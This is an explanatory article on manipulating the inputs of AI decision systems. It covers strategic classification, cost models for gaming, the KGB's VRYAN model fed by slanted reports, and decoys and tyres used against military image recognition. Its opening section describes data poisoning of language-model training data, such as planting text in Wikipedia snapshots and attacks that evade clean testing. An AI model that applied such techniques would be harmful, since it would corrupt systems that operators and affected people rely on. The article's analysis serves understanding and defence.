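# Why states, companies and officials feed AI decision systems false or biased data

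## What AI decision systems take in, and when falsifying it pays

Children who grow up with many books at home tend to do well at school. A school that chose its pupils with a statistical model might therefore count their parents' books, and the count would help predict performance until parents found out and filled their attics with books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this hypothetical case, and its title has become the name for the study of decision rules whose subjects change their data to get a better result.

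An AI decision system is software that turns data into a score, forecast, recommendation or action that people or other machines rely on. Banks use these systems to judge loan applications, employers use them to sort candidates, and armed forces use them to interpret sensor data. Most depend on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases. A program that sorts cases into classes, such as "accept" and "reject", is called a classifier.

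People with an interest in an AI system's output can often tamper with its input. Some parents do this to get their child a school place, and states, companies and officials usually have more at stake. The practice is older than AI. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists forerunners that include ideological editing campaigns on Wikipedia, link farms that distort search rankings, and coordinated posting meant to fake a consensus.

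### Where the data enters

Before anyone uses a model, it learns from training data. For a large language model (LLM), the kind that runs chatbots, this data includes text gathered in bulk from the web, where almost anyone can publish. Data brokers, contractors and people who share ready-made models online can also influence training. Changes to training data tend to last. Wikipedia distributes periodic snapshots of itself, so a planted passage stays in the copy that developers download even after an editor has corrected the live page. Hershkovitz cites research estimating that well-timed tampering could alter up to 6 or 7% of a snapshot's text. Altering training data or stored reference material to change a system's later output is usually called data poisoning. Ordinary testing may miss it because a well-designed attack doesn't reduce the model's accuracy on clean test cases.

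Retrieval happens after training, when someone asks a question. A chatbot that searches the web or a company's document store before answering draws on whatever it finds, so a new page can change its answer without retraining. Anyone can try to get a page into a public search index, but mostly only staff and the people who supply the documents can add to a private store.

Live inputs are data about the case being decided, such as a radar return, a camera picture, a bank balance or an incoming email. The person or thing being observed usually has the easiest access, because the data describes them. A spammer writes the message that the spam filter reads, and an army partly controls what its enemy's cameras see, so both can change the input without altering the software.

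People also supply data directly, through reports from field offices, answers on forms, and labels. A label is a tag, such as "spam" or "tank", that identifies what a training example shows. Labels become part of the training data, but different people can alter them, often low-paid online workers whom the developer never meets. Hershkovitz's memorandum cites a study of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in which 25 to 35% of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. Much of that may be carelessness. Hershkovitz infers that 3 to 5% of labellers acting together could shift a model's behaviour, which is plausible, but a study of response quality can't establish it.

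### Who alters it, and what counts as manipulation

An outside adversary, such as a hostile state or a criminal group, gains when the operator gets something wrong. Computer security researchers have studied this kind of manipulator most closely. A taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts attacks on machine learning by when in the system's life they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A presentation by Vassilev, a researcher at the institute, lists the capabilities: control over the training set, the model or the source code, or only the ability to send the system queries. An adversary may want the system to fail generally or to give one particular wrong answer, which is harder to notice because everything else still works.

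A party judged by an AI system wants a good result for itself but may not be opposed to the operator. Hardt and colleagues contrast this with early work on spam and intrusion detection, which treated one side's gain as the other's loss. When a good college admits a good student, for example, both benefit.

The operator's own staff already have access that outsiders must gain. An employee, a contractor or an official who files the figures may want output that pleases a superior, meets a target or helps a client. An insider can also act for an outsider, as when a foreign intelligence service recruits a contractor.

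States, companies and officials can mislead an AI decision system with either false or biased data. False data misstates a fact, for example by listing income that an applicant never earned. Biased data may be accurate item by item, but its selection or wording tilts the result, as when someone removes the bad reviews from a file of genuine customer reviews. Checking each item will expose the invented income but not the missing reviews.

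Data is often bad without anyone having manipulated it, because clerks mistype, sensors fail, and the world changes after a model has learned from it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), in guidance written with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and others, distinguishes maliciously modified data from "data drift", the gradual change in real-world inputs that makes an ageing model less accurate. Both can produce the same wrong output, so an error alone is poor evidence of an attack.

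Not every deliberate change to an input counts as manipulation. In the loan model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), the lender wants to know whether an applicant can repay but sees only a credit score. An applicant can raise the score by becoming a better borrower or by finding a trick that changes only the score. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) defines improvement as changing both the hidden attribute and the visible feature, and gaming as changing only the feature. A tactic can be legal and still count as gaming. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) puts hiring a tutor to learn test tricks in the same broad class as cheating on the test, because it assumes that neither makes the student more able to graduate.

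Gaming usually costs less than real improvement, so subjects tend to choose it in a single encounter. Huang and colleagues show why repeated dealings can change this: real skill partly carries over to the next test, while a faked result has to be faked again. In their model, the long-run cost of a unit of improvement is (1 − βγ) × c, where c is its immediate cost, β is the weight the subject gives to the future and γ is the share of skill that survives from one period to the next. With invented values of 10 for c, 0.9 for β and 0.8 for γ, the long-run cost is 2.8. If a unit of gaming costs 4, a well-designed series of tests may encourage honest effort; if it costs 2, no series of tests will. Repeated testing may therefore help with borrowers and suppliers who keep coming back, but not with a hostile army, which has no wish to become what the system is looking for.

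### When one manipulation pays

For a single decision, the manipulator's calculation fits on one line. Manipulation pays when

change in the probability of the wanted result × value of that result > cost of the change + chance of being caught × penalty.

Suppose a supplier can raise its chance of winning a contract by 10 percentage points by inflating the delivery records that a purchasing system reads. In this invented example, the contract is worth 1,000 to the supplier, so the expected gain is 0.10 × 1,000 = 100. Falsifying the records costs 60, and a 5% chance of a 500 penalty adds an expected 25, for a total of 85. The manipulation pays because the expected gain exceeds this cost. The break-even contract value is 850, so the manipulation would not pay for a contract worth 500, where the expected gain is only 50.

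If the contract is again worth 1,000, an auditor can remove the profit by raising the chance of detection from 5% to above 8%, because 60 + 0.08 × 500 = 100.

Value here means value to the manipulator, and the probabilities are the manipulator's own guesses, which may be wrong. The five quantities also vary widely between kinds of manipulator. An official who changes one figure on a form may spend almost nothing but risk a career, while a foreign state may spend heavily and face no court that can punish it. The line also treats the manipulator as indifferent to risk, which few people are. A higher value makes a given manipulation more attractive, but whether higher stakes make data worse overall depends partly on how much more checking they bring.

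Alhanouti and colleagues use a simpler condition, under which the subject acts only if the change turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than the acceptance is worth. Their formula has no term for detection or penalty, so it matches the longer condition only when the change is certain to succeed and nobody is ever caught. They focus on the cost, which most earlier models hold fixed but which they argue depends on the rule itself. A rule that closes one route to acceptance can change the cost of another. When colleges made admission tests optional during the pandemic, for example, demand and prices for test preparation fell, and spending moved to essay coaching and extracurricular activities.

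### A published rule and the people it judges

Hardt and colleagues model the situation as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury moves first and publishes a classifier. Contestant studies it and may then change the data, at a cost both players know. Economists call a game with this order of play a Stackelberg game. Jury wants its verdict on the altered data to match the correct verdict on the original data. Contestant receives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, minus the cost of any change. Going from rejection to acceptance is therefore worth 2, so Contestant changes the data only when it can gain acceptance at a cost below 2.

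In another example with invented numbers, a lender accepts anyone with a loan score of 600 or more. A loan is worth 1,000 to each applicant, each faked point costs the applicant 20, and nobody gets caught.

| Honest score | Points needed | Cost of faking them | What the applicant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 610 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| 590 | 10 | 200 | Moves to 600 |
| 560 | 40 | 800 | Moves to 600 |
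| 540 | 60 | 1,200 | Stays at 540 |

Nobody continues from 600 to 620, because the extra 20 points would cost 400 and bring no benefit. Scores therefore cluster at or just above the threshold, and an investigator can look for that cluster.

If the lender knows what faking costs, it should respond by raising the cutoff to 649. An applicant with an honest 600 then needs 49 points, pays 980 and comes out slightly ahead. An applicant with an honest 599 needs 50 points, which cost the full 1,000, and so has no reason to fake them. The lender gets exactly the borrowers it wanted, but deserving applicants with honest scores from 600 to 648 must now pay to fake points for a loan they would have received under the original rule without faking any.

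Hardt and colleagues prove that a shifted threshold of this kind comes close to the best possible result when the cost function is what they call separable. Roughly, this means that each state has its own price, as with books, and the cost of moving between two states is the difference in price. For cost functions in general, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. They also tested the method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when the modelled spammers gamed only a little and the researchers' estimate of the costs was partly wrong.

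Operators often prefer to keep the rule secret. Hardt and colleagues doubt that they can, since rules leak and outsiders can work them out from past decisions. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, argue that secrecy can make matters worse. In their model, people who can't see today's rule respond to a weighted average of earlier ones, much as applicants look up last year's cut-off score. They may then change their data in ways the decision-maker did not expect. The worst-case number of mistakes can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ reflects how long people remember old rules. At a γ of 0.9, the factor is 10. In other conditions, the factor is the number of different profiles that people can disguise as a single one. These are worst-case results for a setting in which some perfect rule exists. They show that hiding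 a rule can backfire, but not that any particular bank would lose by doing so.

### People who do not calculate so neatly

Everyone in the loan table correctly calculates whether manipulation is worthwhile. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Rational Illusion* that real people don't, drawing on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice. People weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. If losses count 1.25 times as much, a gain of 9 against a loss of 8 looks like 9 against 10, and the person passes up a manipulation that would have left them better off. People also judge their chances from a rough idea of where they stand, and they misjudge probabilities. In the paper's illustration, they treat an 80% chance as if it were 60% and a 5% chance as if it were 20% (the paper's own formula gives about 13% for the 5% chance, which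 is still too high).

A decision-maker who expects people to calculate perfectly can make two kinds of error. When the lender raises its cutoff to 649, a borrower with a true score of 610 who can't face the cost of faking 39 points, or never thinks of it, loses a loan that the lender wanted to give. Lv and colleagues call this over-defence. An applicant with a true score of 580 who dreads rejection might spend 1,400, more than the loan is worth, to fake 70 points and be approved. They call this under-defence.

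How much this reduces accuracy in practice is harder to say. On a credit dataset, a classifier built for rational applicants got 76.1% of cases right when the applicants behaved rationally and 69.5% when they did not. The alternative that Lv and colleagues propose reached 82.4% with the irrational applicants. But the researchers simulated all of these applicants and gave the irrational ones biases from the same behavioural economics their method is based on, so the test probably overstates how well the method works.

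The objection doesn't change the broad pattern. In the credit example that Lv and colleagues use, applicants just below the line tend to make small adjustments and those far below it give up, which is close to what the table shows. But no lender can count on applicants to move exactly 49 points. The objection may also apply less to states and large companies, which can pay people to estimate the costs and can try again after a failure, though an official afraid of losing a job might well overestimate a small risk of exposure. There is less evidence from real people with money at stake than there is theory, but a phone-data experiment in Kenya provides some.

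### Motive, attempt and effect

If the expected benefit of falsifying data outweighs the cost, that shows only that someone had a motive. They may never try, and an attempt may change nothing. Even careful writing on the subject can blur the differences between motive, attempt and effect. The summary of Hershkovitz's memorandum calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", while a later chapter describes attacks on the training of deployed LLMs as "largely theoretical". Both can be true, because people have planted material and researchers have shown that poisoning works in tests, but someone who read only the summary would get a stronger impression of the threat. Israel's National Cyber Directorate and its defence ministry's research directorate supported the memorandum, and guarding against such threats is part of their work.

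Three questions therefore apply to every case. Who gains from the altered output? Did they alter training data, material for retrieval, a live input, or a report or label that someone supplied? And has anyone shown that a decision differed from the one clean data would have produced?

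## The KGB's computer model of nuclear attack

In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet Union's security and foreign intelligence service, began running a computer model that it hoped would warn of an American nuclear attack. The model was called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The name, often shortened to RYaN, also came to cover a worldwide effort by Soviet intelligence officers to spot preparations for such an attack. Military and economic specialists built the program, which combined weighted indicators into a score. Nothing suggests that it learned from examples, as machine learning systems do. It is still a precedent for today's AI decision systems, because it gave Soviet leaders a computed score while the KGB was collecting reports that the people writing them did not believe.

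*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, gives the fullest public description of the software. The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials, but its account is second-hand because it never saw the model's individual data elements. The US government declassified part of the report in 2015.

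### What the model measured

In the late 1970s the KGB told the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's top committee, that it could no longer assess the balance of power without a computer. Its analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it gained decisive overall superiority. If that was right, continuously measuring the two sides' relative strength would give warning long before an attack.

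According to the advisory board, the database held 40,000 weighted elements. They covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts reportedly thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The State Planning Committee sent classified figures on the Soviet budget, workforce, natural resources and currency reserves.

The model gave the United States a fixed value of 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. The specialists considered their country safe from a first strike at 60 but would have preferred 70. Below a critical threshold of 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The Politburo reportedly received results once a month. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

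The formula has never become public, but a simple weighted index shows how such a score behaves. Suppose a country scores 50 for its economy, 60 for its armed forces and 40 for political stability, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The total is 25 + 18 + 8 = 51. If officials who want to sound vigilant lower the political stability score to 20, the total drops to 47. A leader who reads only the total cannot tell whether the country weakened or the officials became more nervous.

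A large database protects against careless errors much better than against distortion from a shared motive. In an invented example with 40,000 elements of equal weight, each with a random error of about 10 points, the errors would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only 10 ÷ √40,000, or 0.05 points. But if staff lowered every figure by 5 points, the total would fall by the full 5, enough to turn a 45 into a 40. No single group of KGB staff controlled every element, but adding more data of the same kind would not have removed a shared bias.

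### From a local newspaper to Moscow

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then the KGB's chairman, told a large KGB conference that the new American administration was preparing for war. He made strategic military intelligence the service's top priority. KGB stations abroad, known as residencies, soon received lists of things to watch.

The most detailed surviving list of indicators comes from the files of the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, introduces 233 pages of these files, which the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, published in translation. The pages include a KGB catalogue of 292 political, military, intelligence, civil defence and economic indicators, some of which concern the White House parking lot. Earlier instructions had told officers in London to estimate the level of stocks in blood banks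 and to watch the heads of churches.

Fischer traces these odd choices to 1941 in *Threat Perception, Scare Tactic, or False Alarm?*, an article he wrote as a CIA historian. Stalin distrusted reports from agents because an enemy could plant them, so he asked for indirect signs that an enemy could not hide or fake. His head of military intelligence decided to track the price of mutton in occupied Europe. He reasoned that a German army heading into a Russian winter would need sheepskin coats, and that slaughtering so many sheep would make meat cheaper. Hitler expected to win by autumn and did not prepare for winter, so the invasion came without the expected drop in price. Four decades later, Moscow told its London officers to monitor the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are unpaid.

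Indirect signs of this kind may be hard for an enemy to manipulate, but the people who collect them can still distort them. In March 1984 the head of the London residency had an officer report on a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in England. The residency had found the story in a British newspaper, but sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a format London had not used for more than three years. The same month a junior officer sent a second urgent message after listening to a BBC report. Another report described a local campaign for blood donors, because the instructions asked for evidence of blood drives. KGB field reports usually named no specific source, so a reader in Moscow could not easily tell whether the information came from a well-placed agent or a newspaper.

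Most of this data was biased rather than false. The exercise and the blood drive were real, but the reports left out the context, and the report on the exercise was marked urgent.

It is uncertain how much such reports changed the computed score. The advisory board states that even innocuous items entered "the data base", but it does not show which of the 40,000 elements a blood drive could have changed. The model compared the strength of two countries, whereas the officers were looking for signs of an imminent attack. Fischer, in the collection by Schaefer and colleagues, notes that the KGB and the Stasi do not appear to have ranked the 292 indicators or given them numerical weights. The Stasi files also mention software problems that apparently remained unsolved. The computer's location is in some doubt, because Oleg Gordievsky, the main witness from inside the KGB, described a similar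 model at the Ministry of Defence. It is safest to treat the computer model and the watch abroad as related efforts under one name. Data plausibly flowed from the watch to the model, but this is unproven.

### Why officers reported what they did not believe

Gordievsky was the second-ranking KGB officer in London and a secret agent of British intelligence, which smuggled him out of the Soviet Union in 1985. In the account that Schaefer and colleagues quote, he called the effort "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". Moscow required officers to send alarming information even if they were sceptical of it, then became alarmed by what they sent and asked for more.

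The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board gave a similar account. None of the London political officers who worked on VRYAN believed an attack was close. Two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was wrong, and they suspected the residency was partly to blame because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters. Much of the board's detail about London probably came from Gordievsky too, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

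From February 1983, KGB residencies had to report every two weeks even if they had nothing new, so in principle an officer could write that nothing had happened. The board records no punishment for doing so. The London residency often failed to send its report at all, and Moscow responded with reminders.

The rewards, however, all went to people who found something. When headquarters praised London's VRYAN work in March 1984, it called the blood-donor report especially interesting. The head of the programme described Czechoslovak reporting on the US Federal Emergency Management Agency as "priceless" and rated the Czechoslovak civilian service second only to the KGB. The East Germans reportedly came third. An officer who wrote that there was no danger would have been contradicting Andropov, who led the country from November 1982 until his death in February 1984, and would probably have lost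 favour. He might also have shared the blame for a catastrophe if he had dismissed a real warning, whereas passing on a trivial item would only have wasted a cable. These risks are inferred from the incentives and are not recorded in the documents.

These officers had a clear incentive to slant a report, by the same calculation set out earlier for a single manipulation of a supplier's delivery records. They risked almost nothing, since detection was unlikely when reports carried no sources and headquarters was very unlikely to penalise excessive vigilance. Even a small reward, such as a word of praise or a quiet fortnight, was therefore enough.

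Headquarters sometimes sent London supporting material with its new requests, such as an assessment that treated a NATO paper on better crisis communications as another "significant sign" of a planned attack. Officers who read this had even more reason to think that Moscow wanted alarming reports.

Vadim Bakatin, the KGB's last chairman, dismissed RYaN's reports as regular statements that a given country did not intend to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. The surviving monthly KGB summaries, from 1986 to 1989, are also fairly sober. In one on Able Archer 87, a NATO exercise, the KGB noted that the alliance had only simulated the move from peace to war. The pressure to send alarming reports may therefore have been strongest in 1983 and early 1984, the period that Gordievsky saw from London.

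Some of the programme's managers also saw the danger. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the East German spy chief Markus Wolf that the indicators needed revision and raised "the problem of not getting deceived". Wolf wanted continual checks on whether a development amounted to a crisis.

The bias came from the KGB's own staff, without any enemy planting false data. But the officers in London were exaggerating a fear that also had other causes, including American actions. Fischer describes American squadrons that flew straight at Soviet airspace and turned away at the last minute, in a campaign to unsettle Soviet leaders. The FBI told the advisory board that some US double agents had handed over material that a reader could take as evidence of plans for a first strike.

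### How close 1983 came to war

The argument over the danger centres on Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise held from 7 to 11 November 1983 to practise the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Some moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to delivery units, and the Soviet air forces suspended nearly all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.

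Two American intelligence estimates in 1984 dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda and concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The advisory board rejected that judgement six years later. It believed that at least some leaders' fear was real and that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It was more cautious about the exercise itself, writing that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge and that American intelligence had found no large-scale preparations for war. The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?* (2015), a commentary from an Australian policy institute, goes further and describes the world in 1983 as on the edge of nuclear war. It relies heavily on the board's report, so it adds little independent evidence.

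Sceptics accept that the intelligence alert existed but doubt that it nearly led to war. Fischer considered RYaN genuine but called Gordievsky's claim about Able Archer "questionable". Gordievsky published a large collection of KGB cables, but it did not include the urgent message that Moscow was said to have sent during the exercise. A specialist who later questioned Soviet political and military leaders found none who had heard of Able Archer. Fischer also reports that in 1994 the historian Raymond Garthoff questioned whether Soviet leaders could have believed in an American surprise attack. He also points to a British motive, since Margaret Thatcher's government wanted Ronald Reagan to soften his policy towards Moscow. British sources told an American journalist that London had used Gordievsky's material to influence Reagan. Gordievsky's reports about slanted intelligence may therefore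 have been slanted too by the time they reached Washington.

The Stasi files strengthened the sceptical case. In his contribution to Schaefer and colleagues, Fischer admits that the stark tone of the cables had mesmerised him and other commentators. Andropov told the head of the Stasi in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one, adding that he might be wrong. At a Politburo meeting in May 1983, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko said he thought the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without good reason. These private remarks suggest that the leaders were worried but did not expect an imminent attack. They don't establish what the same men thought in November 1983, and no RYaN summary from that month has come to light.

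### Whether the score changed a decision

Almost all the top Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, and the advisory board suspected that a model meant to quantify a confusing balance of power would have appealed to them. According to one passage in its report, whose source was censored, the Soviet Union would have attacked first within a few weeks if the score had dropped below 40. Yet the board found no connection between the model and any military operational plan, and no evidence that the Politburo had prepared contingency plans based on its results. In a 1988 estimate, US intelligence said only that the results might have added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters.

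The timing is also evidence against a strong effect. The score was 45 in 1984, only five points above the threshold of 40, but the fear began to fade that autumn and had largely gone by early 1985. The board attributes the change to other causes, including the departure of several of the most suspicious leaders and the fact that the expected attack never came. A fall below the threshold might still have mattered a great deal.

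The low score doesn't prove that the data was bad, because honest data might have produced a score almost as low as the one the Politburo received. American simulations that approximated the model suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their military aims. Without the model's elements and their weights, nobody can work out what score candid reports would have produced.

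Decisions inside the intelligence services are better documented. The slanted reports from London earned praise and requests for more of the same kind of material. In 1984, as officers in London and Moscow began to treat the guidance as a ritual, the KGB set up a new division for RYaN and allotted it 300 posts. Its monthly reports on signs of a surprise nuclear attack continued until at least April 1989, more than a year after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles.

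## Decoys and corrupted data aimed at military AI

KGB officers distorted their own side's picture of the enemy, but on a battlefield the enemy usually does this. Militaries now use software for part of their scouting. Some drones and missiles carry programs that pick out targets in camera images. At headquarters, decision-support systems combine satellite pictures, intercepted calls and other data, then rank possible targets or propose ways to strike them.

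Armies want these systems mainly for their speed. *Beyond Targeting*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. If the output is the same, each person now does the work of 100 and has much less time to question any single target.

An enemy who misleads such a system may get it to waste a weapon. A missile that hits a plywood launcher can't hit a real one, and every army's best missiles are scarce. Deception can also save a real aircraft by making the software fail to recognise it. Even a deception that fails can gain time. Lieutenant Colonel Trevor Alexander and Captain Christopher Burlison, two American air defence officers writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describe how Ukraine uses dummies of the Patriot, its main defence against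 ballistic missiles. By the time Russian analysts recognise a dummy, the real battery has fired or moved.

Decoys may do more damage by making commanders distrust a targeting system than by wasting any single missile. Suppose a system flags 100 sites a day and 90 of them are real. If decoys add 60 false alarms a day, only 90 of 160 alerts, or 56%, are correct, even though the system finds real targets as well as before. Commanders who have struck several dummies may start to ignore the correct alerts too.

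The law of war also permits ruses such as decoys and camouflage, so the penalty in the earlier calculation is close to zero. The enemy mainly has to consider what resources the deception requires and whether it will work.

### The tyres on Russian bombers

In late August 2023, satellite pictures of Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles from the Ukrainian border, showed coverings on several long-range bombers. Sharper pictures showed that the coverings were tyres. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* (2023) counted at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 bombers with tyres along the top of the fuselage and, on some Tu-95s, along the wings. DroneXL (2024), citing The Barents Observer, reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of bombers at Olenya, a base inside the Arctic Circle.

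The pictures can't show why tyres were placed on the wings of some Russian fighter jets, and Russia has not explained it, as SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* points out. Some observers thought the tyres were shields against drones. The War Zone thought it more likely that they were meant to confuse missiles that find a target by comparing sensor images with a stored picture.

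Its argument is based largely on timing. Ukraine had just adapted the Neptune, an anti-ship missile, to hit targets on land. A Ukrainian official told The War Zone that satellite navigation brings the missile to the area, where an infrared camera looks for a match with a pre-loaded image. Missiles of this kind generally abort the attack if they find no match. Crude drones had attacked Engels-2 repeatedly before then, but nobody had seen tyres on the bombers. Russia's Black Sea Fleet had also repainted some of its warships around the time Ukraine began using the Storm Shadow, a cruise missile with similar guidance.

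This inference is reasonable but has gaps. The adapted Neptune's claimed range of about 250 miles was too short to reach Engels-2 without further changes, though Russia may have been preparing for a later version. Matching a scene to a stored picture is also an old technique that doesn't require a trained model. The War Zone found no proof at the time that Ukraine's long-range drones could recognise targets this way.

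Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, made the link to AI at a think-tank discussion in September 2024. She offered a "classic unclassified example": if someone puts tyres on a plane's wings, many computer vision models have difficulty identifying it as a plane. She was describing how models tend to respond, and did not cite intelligence about Russian intentions or report that any missile had missed. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* nevertheless presented her remarks as official confirmation of Russia's purpose. Business Insider was more careful, writing that the tactic can be used to confuse weapons.

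Nobody has shown publicly that the tyres saved a bomber. Ground crews must take them off before each flight and put them back afterwards, and they would feed a fire that even a small drone could start. Russia's continued use of them suggests that someone thought they were worth the trouble. There is therefore fairly good evidence that Russia tried to defeat machine recognition, but no evidence that it worked.

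Moore was concerned about how slowly armies correct their models. She wanted soldiers near the front to be able to label new pictures and have a model retrained on them. If that takes six months, she said, the enemy can replace the tyres with something else the next day and break the model again.

In November 2026, Russian forces were placing uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns in pickup trucks along roads in occupied Ukraine, according to *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. Russian military bloggers had reported that Ukraine was attacking these roads with Hornet-2 drones, which can identify targets by machine vision. UNN thought the mannequins were probably a response to these attacks but found no reliable data on whether they work. They might equally be meant to fool human drone pilots.

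### What a decoy costs and what it draws

Metinvest, Ukraine's largest steelmaker, began making fake weapons from boxes and rubbish when Russian troops approached one of its plants in 2022. By September 2023 it had supplied more than 250 decoys and could make 10 to 15 a month, according to a Financial Times article in The Irish Times (2023). A dummy of a Soviet-designed howitzer took four days to build, and the most complicated dummy radar took up to a month. Each decoy cost between a few hundred and a few thousand euros. The plant manager considered a decoy successful if it was destroyed, and his team changed the design if one stood untouched for too long.

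Other decoys cost more, such as the vehicles with a metal frame and an engine that a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman described in Ukrinform's *Iskander missile costs up to $4M whereas decoy it destroys is worth*. War on the Rocks' *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026) gives prices for Russian decoy drones and for the cheap attack drones that now dominate the front. Its author fought at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine and later founded a decoy company, so he has experience of the subject but also a commercial interest in it.

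| Decoy | Cost | Weapon it may draw | Cost of weapon | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metinvest dummy radar | $1,000 | Russian Kh-35 missiles | About €1 million | Plant manager, in The Irish Times |
| Ukrainian decoy vehicle | $10,000–25,000 | Russian Iskander ballistic missile | Up to $4 million | Air Force spokesman, in Ukrinform |
| Russian unarmed decoy drone | Under $10,000 | Western interceptor missile | Several hundred thousand dollars to several million | War on the Rocks |
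| High-end inflatable armoured vehicle | $10,000–100,000 | Small attack drone, without special sensor or explosive | About $400 | War on the Rocks |

On money alone, a $25,000 decoy that might draw a $4 million missile pays for itself if its chance of doing so exceeds about 0.6%. Missile prices are uncertain, and a source in Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024) put Iskanders at $1 million to $3 million, but even at $1 million the decoy needs only a 2.5% chance. Decoys are harder to justify on cost against small drones. A $10,000 inflatable would have to draw 25 drones at $400 each to recover its cost, unless it also protected something more valuable or cleared a route for an attack.

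The best-known claim of success concerns wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher. In 2022 an unnamed senior Ukrainian official, whose government had an interest in publicising the result, told The Washington Post that the decoys had drawn at least 10 Kalibr cruise missiles. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles* says this took a few weeks, whereas Ukrainska Pravda, citing the same newspaper, says one week. Estimates of a Kalibr's price run from $1 million to $6.5 million, so if the official was right, Russia wasted between $10 million and $65 million on the first 10 missiles.

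Alexander and Burlison write that by the end of 2025, Russian officials had claimed to have destroyed as many as ten Patriot systems, although Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still using Patriots. The two officers treat this as proof that the decoys work. The claims give that view some support, but officials also exaggerate enemy losses for audiences at home.

These successes mostly involved fooling people. Russian crews watched drone video, often degraded by jamming, and passed on coordinates. The War on the Rocks article presents the effect of decoys on automated classifiers as a hypothesis, because nobody outside the enemy's forces can see the classifiers' output. Any advantage is expected to be brief, according to the article, since a model retrained on confirmed fakes can learn to reject them.

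Decoys can also backfire. A Ukrainian producer told Ukrainska Pravda that careless use of dummies can lead Russian forces to scout more thoroughly before they fire. Real equipment nearby would then be in more danger.

### Chinese plans to deceive enemy AI

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), treat an opponent's AI as a target. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, from November 2025, describes a night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Blue Force appeared to destroy the Red Force's artillery, but when the controllers stopped the exercise, they revealed that Blue had lost more than half of its firing units. Red's commander had set out dummy guns and imitated the signals of real troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting picked the dummies, and Blue gave away its positions by firing at them.

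The account comes from the winning commander and doesn't separate the errors of Blue's software from those of its officers. But it shows another reason to deceive an automated system, which is that an enemy who shoots at a decoy reveals where the shot came from.

In May 2025 PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, divided warfare against military AI into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power. Attacks on data include feeding an opponent junk or corrupted examples and changing how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors. Attacks on algorithms exploit weaknesses in how a model reaches its decisions. Attacks on computing power range from strikes on data centres to floods of electronic noise that keep processors busy. The newspaper recommended attacking all three at once.

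PLA writers have the same worry about their own side. A month earlier, PLA Daily had warned that commanders could become dependent on the technology and amplify bias in its training data. It called for simulations to include deception so that officers practise overruling bad advice. An air force drone regiment had already added false targets to its drills in August 2023. This evidence does not establish that China has deceived a foreign military's AI, but it does show that units are training for such deception.

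Chinese companies sell equipment that suits these plans. Defense One lists camouflage from Huaqin Technology that hides radar, infrared and visual signatures, coatings and signal simulators from Yangzhou Spark, and full-size inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts from JX Gauss. Russia has apparently used inflatable aircraft, tanks and air defence systems from China in the war in Ukraine, according to El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Telegraph. Some of the aircraft cost a few hundred dollars. One maker is called Gauss and is probably JX Gauss.

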